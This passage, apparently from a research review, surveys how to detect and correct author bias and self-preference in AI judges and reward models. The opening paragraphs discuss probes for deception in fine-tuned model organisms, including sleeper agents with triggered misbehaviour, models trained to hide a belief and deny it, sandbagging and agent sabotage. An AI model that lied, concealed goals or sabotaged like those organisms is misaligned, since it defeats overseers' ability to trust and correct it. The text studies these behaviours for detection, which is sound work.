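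Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed this with 33 such models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Some had learned false facts about baking, some gave risky financial advice, and some were hiding a secret word. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts, averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens, and translated that difference into words. For a model trained on false baking facts, the top words included "Culinary". When they added the difference to a model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text resembling its training data.

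An AI agent given these results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and identified details over 30 times better. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, but some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

Suppose a probe's honest examples come from the original model and its deceptive ones from a fine-tuned version. The probe can then reach an AUROC of 1 by detecting the effects of fine-tuning alone. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that a probe trained this way also flagged about 99% of the examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models.

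This resembles the problem of two authors, except that the cue is in the model processing the text rather than in the text itself. The cue appeared even on web pages that neither model had written, so rewriting or paraphrasing the examples would not remove it. Taking the honest examples from the fine-tuned model as well removes the simplest form of the problem, because the constant part of the trace then appears with both honest and deceptive examples.

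Even within one model, special training may make deception unusually easy to detect. In 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave after a certain trigger, were about to misbehave. It attributed this to how prominently the models' activations represent whether a prompt will set off the bad behaviour. It left open whether the same would hold for deception that arose naturally.

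Fine-tuning can also make a probe look worse. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms from two versions of Qwen to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. To check that a model really held the hidden belief, they kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, for which guessing gives 0.5. The median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones for the Apollo Research recipe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?"

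To test whether the fine-tuning caused the probes' poor results, they gave ordinary models the same secret about the user's gender in a system prompt. The "did you lie?" probe then scored 0.85, so the fine-tuning probably caused its drop. The Apollo Research recipe was near chance even with the prompted secret, which suggests that it doesn't suit this kind of lie. Its AUROC on the fine-tuned models' lies was still 0.75, so a badly placed threshold explains part of its poor accuracy there.

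Cooney and colleagues also examined seven families of earlier model organisms and found limited evidence that those models believed the opposite of what they said. A model that has only learned to repeat a false statement may have no lie in its activations for a probe to detect, so poor probe results on such models are as hard to interpret as good ones.

More recent probes have done better on a demanding test. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) trained probes on a new dataset and tested them on 14 scenarios in which an AI agent may commit sabotage. Nearly all the probes improved with model size, and most had AUROCs above 0.90 on the largest models. The study also asked model organisms about a hidden goal they have and one they don't. The honest and deceptive answers then come from the same fine-tuned model, so a probe can't separate them just by detecting fine-tuning.

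## How can one test whether a judge is scoring the author?

Someone who has built or bought a learned judge can look for favouritism in the labelled data, in the judge's verdicts and, if the judge is an open model, in its activations. The tests below start with the one that takes the least work. Most of them need a record of who wrote each text, which many datasets don't include.

### Predict the label from the author alone

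One can measure how often the authors' names alone predict which text is labeled better. With two authors, this is the stronger author's win rate, which was 80% in the earlier example of 1,000 pairs. With more authors, one can fit the Bradley–Terry formula with a single strength per author and check its predictions on new pairs. Suppose three authors have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and each is compared with the others equally often. The strongest author beats the weakest in 80% of their pairs, and the stronger author wins 67% of the other pairs, so always picking the stronger author is right 71% of the time. A judge that is right 75% of the time on such data is only four points more accurate than that.

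The idea comes from natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, which should make the task impossible. On SNLI, the largest of their ten datasets, the classifier was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. It beat that baseline on six of the ten datasets, and on one of them it also beat the best published system, which read both sentences.

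In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) applied a similar test to authors. They used three datasets in which a few paid workers had written most of the examples, and gave a language model each writer's ID along with the text. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on the inference dataset MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could be due to chance.

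Authorship can be a problem even when adding the writer's ID brings only a small gain, because the model may already recognise the writer from the text. When Geva and colleagues trained the same model to identify writers in CommonsenseQA, it achieved F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive.

If the names predict the labels well, a judge could achieve high accuracy by recognising authors. The test doesn't show that any particular judge does so, or that the labels are wrong, since A may simply write better. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports a similar complication when language models choose among multiple-choice answers without seeing the question. Its conclusions about a benchmark change substantially depending on whether it counts every correct answer as a shortcut or considers how the model reached it. If the names predict nothing, favouring an author cannot raise a judge's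 accuracy on that data, but the judge may still have a preference from its base model.

### Cross author with quality

To separate the two influences, collect good and bad texts by every author, using an answer key, program tests or human ratings to decide which are good. Then average the judge's scores for each combination:

| | Good texts | Bad texts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
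| Author B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | |

The author effect is 7.5 − 5.5 = 2, and the quality effect is 7 − 6 = 1. This judge does respond to quality, since it scores good texts above bad ones for both authors. But the author effect is twice as large, so a bad text by A scores higher than a good one by B.

Individual scores vary around these averages. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each cell, and every pair contains one good and one bad text, the judge picks the good one this often:

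| Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|
| Both texts by the same author | 76% |
| A's good text against B's bad text | 98% |
| A's bad text against B's good text | 24% |
| Mix in which A's text is better in 80% of pairs | 83% |
| Mix in which each author's text is better in half | 61% |
| Mix in which A's text is better in 20% of pairs | 39% |

A random slice of the original data would give 83%, which looks good. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) tests classifiers on three mixes like those in the last three rows, though for other shortcuts, such as guessing a person's occupation from their gender. All three mixes use the same 582 biographies, edited where needed to change the cue, so accuracy can't fall just because one mix has harder biographies. Editing a text to read as if somebody else wrote it is much harder.

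A large author effect shows that the judge scores A above B at the same level of quality, as far as the outside standard can measure quality. "Good" can cover a wide range, though, and A's good essays may be better than B's. This matters less for maths answers that are simply right or wrong. The effect also doesn't reveal which feature of A's writing the judge likes. If A writes longer texts, one should compare texts of equal length before calling the result a bias about authors. (The wrong-answer control described earlier fills in only the "bad" column of such a table, with the judge as one of the authors.)

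### Count the informative pairs

The most useful figure in the second table is the 24%, from pairs in which the weaker author wrote the better text. It is also the hardest to measure, because such pairs can be rare. If A writes the better text 80% of the time, 200 of every 1,000 pairs are of this kind, compared with only 50 if A does so 95% of the time. In the biographies, when 95% of cases fit the shortcut, only 15 of the 291 in each class go against it. An accuracy measured on 15 cases has a 95% margin of error of up to 25 percentage points.

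Reducing the margin to five points takes about 384 informative pairs. Collecting them at random gets expensive:

| Share of pairs in which the weaker author's text is better | Random pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,920 |
| 5% | 7,680 |
| 1% | 38,400 |

Producing these pairs deliberately takes less work. For example, one can sample many answers to each question from both A and B, then keep B's correct answers and A's wrong ones. Editing existing texts also works for some cues, but the edits can leave traces, so *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation* edits the same number of texts in each class.

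Telling A to write bad answers is riskier. For the part of *RewardBench 2* that tests factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues took some wrong answers from models instructed to make subtle errors and others from models that made mistakes without being told to. Reward models missed the natural errors more often. A crossed table full of deliberate errors would therefore probably make a judge look more responsive to quality than it is.

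The number of authors matters as well as the number of texts. A and B provide only one comparison between authors, however many texts they write, and they may differ in many ways. Testing a claim such as "this judge favours its own family" requires comparing several families.

### Hold out whole authors

A random split usually puts texts by the same authors in both the training and the test data. One can instead keep some authors out of training and test the judge on them. Geva and colleagues did this with groups of five writers and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups. Some of the groups had written only about 55 questions, so each figure is rough, but a drop in all five is unlikely to be chance. On the other two datasets, some groups did worse than the random split and others did better.

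New writers may also simply write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's questions into the training data, replacing an equal number of other questions. If the writer's questions were just harder, this should barely have helped. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had apparently been unfamiliar with the writer. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, so differences in difficulty probably explain most of the results there.

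Holding out other kinds of groups can also lower a classifier's score. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a hallucination probe tested on questions about scientists. Its AUROC was 0.808 with a random split and 0.626 when all questions about the same scientist stayed together, though another change in procedure may account for some of the gap. A different method's AUROC fell only from 0.819 to 0.794. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier for malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets left out of its training. These studies show how much a random split can overstate a classifier's performance, but they grouped the data by scientist or by source dataset, not by author.

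If accuracy falls on new authors and the difficulty check rules out harder texts, the judge has learned something specific to the authors in its training data, which could be their style or their favourite topics. If accuracy doesn't fall, the judge may still be biased. A reward model that gives a bonus for A's style can still accurately judge pairs by two new authors, C and D, if neither writes like A. The test should therefore also pair new authors with A. Holding out A also requires holding out related models, because models trained on A's text can pick up its style.

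### Use pairs from a single author

If a judge gives a fixed bonus for an author's style, the bonus cancels out when that author wrote both texts, so accuracy on such pairs measures how well the judge recognises quality. A judge that is right on 80% of pairs by different authors but only 50% of pairs by the same author has probably learned little except which author usually wins.

A judge can do well on single-author pairs and still favour one author. The judge in the crossed example gets 76% of these pairs right, yet it ranks A's bad texts above B's good ones. Drafts by one model may also be closer in quality than texts by two different models, which would make single-author pairs harder for any judge.

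Comparing two texts by the same author removes most differences in style. Sun and colleagues had one Llama model write responses with different methods of choosing the next word, then trained a classifier to tell which method had produced each response. For every pair of methods, the classifier was right at most 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

Malik and colleagues use this design in the part of *RewardBench 2* that tests precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". All four answers to a prompt come from the same model. If they came from different models, a reward model might have to compare a good answer that breaks the rule with a poor one that follows it, and neither would be clearly better.

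For the factual questions, sets of four answers by one model were not clearly harder or easier than sets by several models, and reward models' scores on the two versions correlated above 0.85. If the reward models strongly favoured particular authors, they should often have chosen wrong answers in the mixed sets, unless the authors they favoured also tended to be the accurate ones. This makes a large author effect on those questions less likely, though the comparison wasn't designed to measure one.

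### Rewrite every text with one model

If the judge responds to style, giving all texts the same style should reduce the author effect. One can test this by having a third model, unrelated to the judge or the authors, rewrite every text, and then repeating the crossed comparison. If, for example, the author effect falls from 2 to 0.5 while the quality effect stays at 1, style probably accounted for most of the favouritism. If the quality effect also falls to almost nothing, the rewriting has made good and bad texts alike, and the smaller author effect is little evidence that style was the cause.

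Both texts in a pair need to be rewritten. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a study of other shortcuts, such as jargon and list formatting. To test for a preference for jargon, they had a model add jargon to an answer, then rewrite the result without it. They compared these two versions because the original answer would also differ from the jargon version in ways unrelated to jargon.

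Three people then judged each of 100 such pairs per feature. Reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% of cases for list formatting. Without the human verdicts, list formatting would have looked like the worst problem, because reward models chose the answer with it 89.5% of the time.

A test of authorship that uses rewritten texts should also check that the rewriting didn't change their quality. A capable rewriter may correct a faulty calculation or leave out the step that made an answer convincing. Researchers should therefore check the rewritten texts against the answer key or rerun the program tests, and have people compare a sample with the originals.

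An author effect that remains after rewriting could come from content or from leftover style, because paraphrasing leaves much of the author's fingerprint in place. Summaries hide the author better, but they also remove much of what a judge is supposed to assess.

### Change the name and keep the text

An AI judge may also react to being told who wrote a text. To measure this, show it each text once under A's name, once under B's and once with no name. Since the wording is identical, any consistent difference must come from the name. For example:

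| | Shown as A's | Shown as B's |
|---|---|---|
| Text by A | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Text by B | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The name accounts for 0.4 points here and the text for 2. Those 2 points still combine the effects of style and quality, so this test complements the crossed design but can't replace it.

If changing the name on a text changes its score, the judge is responding to an author's reputation, or to its own name, but this doesn't show that it can recognise the author without being given a name. A judge that ignores names may still favour a familiar style. The experiments with names described earlier gave mixed results, so one has to measure the effect for each judge.

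The test suits AI judges, which take instructions and background information in words. It is less informative for a reward model whose training data contained no author names, since such a model may ignore a name simply because it never learned how to use one.

### Look for the author in the activations

Someone with access to a judge's activations can train a probe on them to predict who wrote the text the judge is reading. High accuracy may mean the activations contain the author's identity in an accessible form, but the probe could also have memorised other regularities in its training data.

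Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task by giving every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They proposed measuring a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

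| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

A control for an authorship probe should let the probe use everything except the author. Suppose A wrote 80% of the maths answers in a dataset and B wrote 80% of the history answers. A probe could reach 80% accuracy just by recognising the topic. For the control, the researcher shuffles the authors' names among the maths answers, and separately among the history answers. A probe trained on the shuffled names can still learn that A wrote most of the maths answers, but it can learn nothing about A's style. If the real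 probe is right 95% of the time and the control 80%, the 15-point difference is evidence that the real probe detects authorship beyond topic.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether a model's internal state at some point in its reasoning will help it solve a problem, and earlier positions help more often than later ones. To check that the probes weren't just detecting position, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

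The difference in accuracy between a probe and its control reflects more than memorising, though. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that uses prompts to draw labels out of a language model reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests indicated the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption behind Hewitt and Liang's measure that the activations don't help with random tags.

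Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information about the author is present, not that it affects the verdict. To test whether the judge uses this information, one can estimate the direction in the activations that separates A from B, remove it, and repeat the crossed comparison. If the judge does use it, the author effect should shrink while the quality effect stays, as with rewriting. However, removal can do wider damage. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), erasing the directions for several shortcuts from BERT, a small language model, lowered its accuracy on ordinary test data by about 15 points.

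### Search for shortcuts automatically

All these tests assume that somebody already suspects the author. *UNMASK* is a program that looks for shortcuts without a list of suspects. Ravuru and Srivastava developed it mainly on MNLI, the inference dataset mentioned above. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
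2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and the program merges near-duplicates. On MNLI this reduced 625 proposals to 172.
3. Statistical tests select the patterns that are associated with a label, correcting for the number of patterns tried. Each pattern must pass again on data set aside for this purpose. The program keeps the ten best.
4. The program checks whether the classifier under test gives the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label would be wrong.
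5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without knowing what it should be.
6. If the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the program concludes that the classifier uses the pattern.

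A full run on MNLI cost about ten dollars in language model fees. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half of them from a second dataset of online comments, and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

The editing step matters because classifiers don't use every pattern in their training data. BERT used nine of the ten patterns on MNLI, while the related model RoBERTa used only six. In film reviews, the program found strong links between words like "superb" and positive labels, but removing these words without changing the sentiment hardly affected BERT's predictions. This makes sense because such words express the property that the classifier should measure.

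The pattern most strongly associated with a label on MNLI failed the editing step for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava think the models don't use it. But the test had only 27 edited pairs, which gave it about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. Probability fell by 7.4 points on average, more than it did for two patterns that passed with more pairs, so the result is better treated as inconclusive.

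Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first three steps to *RewardBench 2*. They had no reward model to test there, so the results describe the benchmark's labels and not any judge's behaviour. The table gives each pattern's odds ratio, which is the odds of the stated label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Part of *RewardBench 2* | Pattern | Label | Odds ratio |
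|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Staying on topic | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Apologetic words, such as "sorry" | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factual accuracy | Section headers | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Precise instructions | None of 95 candidates passed | | |

Some of these may not be shortcuts, because refusing is often the right response to a harmful request and refusals tend to contain apologies. The maths phrase is more suspicious. The maths answers come from eight models, and a stock opening like this could easily be the habit of one strong model, in which case it would help identify the author. Counting how often each model used the phrase would show whether this is so.

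The search found nothing for precise instructions, where one model wrote all the answers to each prompt. Shared authorship may explain this, since stylistic habits can't predict the label when the chosen and rejected answers come from the same model. The makeup of this part of the benchmark could also explain it. It has only 160 prompts, and each rule calls for something different, so a single surface pattern is unlikely to mark the right answer across many of them. Ravuru and Srivastava say that the search can't distinguish an absence of surface cues from cues that their patterns can't express.

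This last limit is serious for authorship. *UNMASK* can find a stock phrase or a fondness for headers, but Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it misses biases about style in general, which no single true-or-false rule captures. It would therefore miss a fingerprint spread over hundreds of common words. The panel-based measure that Fein and colleagues used on reward models is better suited to such fingerprints, though it shows a correlation and doesn't prove that the judge relies on them.

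## Which remedies work, and which replace one bias with another?

A developer can try to reduce a judge's bias by changing the training data, modifying the trained judge, or intervening when it reads the texts. Many available remedies were designed for biases involving length, formatting or tone, so success against those may not carry over to authorship bias.

### Reweighting the training data

If author A wrote the better text in 80% of pairs, the simplest correction is to count each of the other pairs four times. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with two cues (A's style and a visible check of the result), A's style then appears in the better text half the time, so the best bonus for it is zero, while the bonus for the check stays at 0.85. The reward model is now right in 70% of pairs, whichever author is stronger. On the original mix, that is worse than following A's style, which was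 right in 80%.

Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 1,000 reweighted pairs carry about as much information as 640 unweighted ones. If A had written the better text in 99% of pairs, the figure would be about 40. If A had written the better text in every pair, no weights could help, and the developer would need good texts by other authors and bad ones by A.

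Two experiments described earlier, by Wang, Chen and colleagues and by Fanconi and colleagues, got better results once authorship no longer determined the label. Both also changed how the labels were made, so neither shows the effect of balancing alone.

Another approach uses counterfactual pairs, in which someone edits a response to change a surface cue and leaves the content alone. A developer can train on such pairs or use them to find out which existing pairs teach a shortcut. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) do the latter in *DynaCF*:

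1. Before training, they apply simple rules to each chosen response to neutralise formatting, padding, tone or stock phrases.
2. During training, the current reward model scores the original and the edited versions against the same rejected response.
3. The average change in the score difference is the pair's sensitivity. An edited version that scores below the rejected response adds a penalty.
4. The pair's weight in the loss is 1 minus its sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1.

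If the chosen response leads by 1.2 and two edited versions lead by 0.7 and 0.9, the average change is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6.

They trained reward models from Qwen3 at 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and tested them on RM-Bench. In the hard part of that benchmark, the worse answer has the more elaborate presentation. Accuracy there rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one, with almost no change on the easy part. Guessing gives 50%, so the smaller model stopped favoring the more elaborate answer but still did no better than chance. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one 0.1.

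When Liu and colleagues computed the sensitivities only once, before training, accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not learned any shortcuts yet, so its sensitivities are of little use for predicting which pairs will teach it to use them.

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) change the loss to counter several cues at once, including length, tone and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). One added term makes training push harder on pairs whose two responses are alike in these respects, so the cues cannot distinguish them. Another penalises any correlation between the cues and the reward. They report better accuracy on several kinds of data that differ from the training set.

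Neither method targets authorship. Ye and colleagues' penalty accepts any numerical cue, so a developer could add similarity to a particular model's style as one. Adapting *DynaCF* would be harder, because it needs edited versions of a text that no longer resemble the author's writing, and even a full paraphrase keeps much of what makes the author identifiable.

### Projecting out a direction

Retraining is unnecessary if one can find the bias in a reward model's activations and subtract it. Fein and colleagues tried this on the five reward models whose sensitivity to style they had measured. For length, they took correct maths solutions in a short and a long version, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction $p$. They then replaced every activation vector $h$ with

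$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The product $p \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $p$. Subtracting the part of $h$ along $p$ leaves the part at right angles to $p$ unchanged. If $p = (1, 0)$ and $h = (3, 4)$, then $h' = (0, 4)$. The reward model then computes its score from $h'$ the same way it did from $h$.

The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct solution above a wrong one. The short correct solutions and the wrong ones averaged about 170 to 185 words, and the long correct ones averaged 477.

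| Reward model | Short correct solution, before | After | Long correct solution, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, on DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Allen Institute, on Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, on Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, on Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, on Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

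The older OpenAssistant model favoured long solutions. The four newer models penalised them, a reversal that Fein and colleagues attribute to the developers' efforts to remove the preference for length from the training data. Projection closed most of the gap in three of these four and little of it in the fourth.

It also worked unevenly on position bias, in which a reward model's accuracy depends on where the correct answer appears in a list. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points in the OpenAssistant model but stayed at about 7.6 in Skywork's Llama-based model.

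Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count any loss of less than five points as acceptable. That threshold is generous, since about five points separate the top five reward models on that benchmark. When the reward models picked the best of 64 maths solutions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the OpenAssistant model, and the other four changed by 0.2 points or less.

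Fein and colleagues count sensitivity to a model's style among the biases that resist this treatment, and write that a simple global correction "cannot work". They did not test this directly. A direct test would remove a style direction and then remeasure how strongly the reward correlates with closeness to that style.

They did run such a test for sycophancy, with poor results. On maths questions that the Allen Institute's model had got wrong, it accepted a user's correct suggestion 96% of the time before the projection and 28% after. On questions it had got right, it accepted wrong suggestions more often after the projection.

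For style, they only trained linear classifiers on the reward models' activations to separate texts by style. The classifiers' AUROC was 0.66–0.85 at first and 0.53–0.62 after they removed one direction. For length, it fell from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77. They take the lower starting values for style as a sign that no single direction captures it. That may be right, but in both cases removing one direction took away most of what a linear classifier could use. Anand and colleagues also found that removing one direction made text from most of the models they studied harder to detect. Their models wrote text rather than scoring it, but the result is a reason to test whether removing the style direction changes reward models' scores.

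### Rewriting the texts

Rewriting the answers is one of the few remedies researchers have tested against authorship bias. Mahbub and Feng lowered self-preference by replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, and raised it by having the judge paraphrase the other answer. In other experiments, rewriting both answers removed roughly a quarter to a half of the measured bias.

The synonyms made all five judges more accurate on pairs where their own answer was wrong. But two of those judges showed no self-preference under the wrong-answer control that Roytburg and colleagues used, so their gain probably came from something other than reduced self-preference. Editing only one answer also requires knowing which answer is the judge's.

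Mahbub and Feng conclude that no rewriting can remove self-preference completely, because that would require the judge's verdicts to be independent of its beliefs about what is correct. They suggest trying instead to keep judges from relying too heavily on their first opinion.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that judges show less harmful self-preference when they reason step by step before deciding. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control. The table gives the controlled difference in percentage points (positive means self-preference).

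| Judge | Maths, direct verdict | Maths, with reasoning | MMLU, direct verdict | MMLU, with reasoning | Code, direct verdict | Code, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 | −12.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 18.9 | 10.3 | −4.8 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
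| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Roytburg and colleagues call the effects inconsistent, citing increases in Qwen models and on MMLU. The increases for the two smaller Qwen models on maths are large. On MMLU, however, the uncontrolled rate rose for four of the five judges, while the controlled difference fell for all five. Across the whole table, the controlled difference fell in 11 of 15 cases, and its average fell from 6.6 points to 4.4.

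The two conditions used different numbers of questions, so the comparison is only rough. For example, Qwen2.5-14B's jump on maths comes from comparing 28 questions with 122. Reasoning seems to help somewhat on factual questions and code, but its effect would need checking for each judge and task before anyone relied on it.

### Pooling judges

If each judge favours only its own text, averaging the judges' scores reduces the bias. With ten judges, a bonus that one of them gives its own text shrinks to a tenth. If three of the ten are related and give that text the same bonus, three tenths of it remains. If all ten favour machine-written text equally, averaging removes none of that bias.

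Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate version in *UDA*. Ten models answered the same prompts and judged the answers. Each judge's verdicts produced Elo ratings, the running scores used in chess, for all ten models. The models' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating they received from the other judges.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a small network to adjust each verdict. It receives numerical summaries of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can learn to discount a preference for text like the judge's own. It outputs a softened verdict and a weight that sets how much the verdict should move the ratings. The training target is the average of all ten judges' original ratings, so the method needs no human labels.

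They applied the network to 100 new prompts for which they had human judgments:

| Method | Spread between judges (rating points) | Average correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge alone | 194 | 0.65 |
| With the network | 71 | 0.81 |
| With the network, but without the judge's own answer as input | 66 | 0.51 |
| Plain average of the ten judges | – | 0.89 |

Self-ratings narrowed to a range of 15% too low to 4% too high. But a plain average of the ten sets of verdicts agreed with people better than the adjusted judges did, so averaging is the better choice for anyone who already has all ten. The network would be more useful to someone who can run only one judge from then on. All these figures are imprecise because each correlation covers only ten models.

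The third row shows that agreement among judges can be poor evidence of accuracy. Without the judge's own answer as input, the judges agreed with each other even more but with people less than before any correction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reinforce a bias that most judges share.

### How a fix can move a bias

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias in a reward model often shifts the problem to another bias. Shortcuts tend to occur together, so a model in training that can no longer gain reward from one may gain it from another.

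In one experiment, a small Llama model was trained against a Skywork reward model, with a penalty subtracted from the reward for every token. At the strongest penalty, average responses shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the drop. Without the penalty, confidence and open-question accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. The experiment doesn't show that higher confidence caused the errors, because shorter answers may also leave less room to work things out.

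The paper's main theorem concerns the usual way of checking a correction, which is to score a fixed set of test texts. It shows that there can be one reward model, one correction, one test set and four starting models for which training ends in four different ways. In the first case, quality improves and no other bias changes. In the second, quality improves but another bias changes too. In the third, another bias changes and quality doesn't improve. In the fourth, quality falls although no other bias changes, which the paper calls overcorrection. Any score computed from the test texts is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each text.

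A simple case shows why. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, of strength $\beta$, the ideal result of training on a reward $r$ is a model that writes a response $y$ with probability proportional to

$$P_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of length, confidence and quality, and these follow a joint bell curve among the starting model's responses. If a correction removes a length bonus of $g$, the average of any other property changes by

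$$-\frac{g}{\beta} \times \text{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{property}).$$

The covariance is positive if longer responses by the starting model tend to have more of the property, and negative if they have less. With $g/\beta = 1$, four starting models could give these results:

| Covariance of length with quality | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
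|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but another bias grows |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Substitution |
| +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The covariances belong to the starting model's own responses, so a test on other texts contains no information about them.

The theorem assumes single responses to single prompts and training that reaches its ideal end point. It also assumes a list of measurable features and a decision about which ones are irrelevant to quality, and it considers only averages. Most importantly, it proves that the four cases can exist, not that they are common. Tests on fixed texts may be informative in practice, but they cannot prove by themselves that a correction works.

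Some evidence suggests that the gap matters. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled responses to all prompts, a published length correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the correlation became negative in four of the five reward models, meaning that longer responses tended to get lower rewards. One of the five models became 3.6 points less accurate at picking the best of 64 maths solutions.

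### What would certify a fix

A second theorem says what evidence would be enough. One trains a model against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, then compares the true quality of their responses and the average of every other suspected bias. This is sufficient almost by definition, since those are the quantities that distinguish the four outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend the following in practice:

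- Use the corrected reward model to train a model or to select among many drafts, and examine the responses that result.
- Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy, not only the bias that the correction targeted.
- Repeat the comparison with at least two starting models from different lineages.
- Report how much the correction changed the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings the same but makes training push harder.

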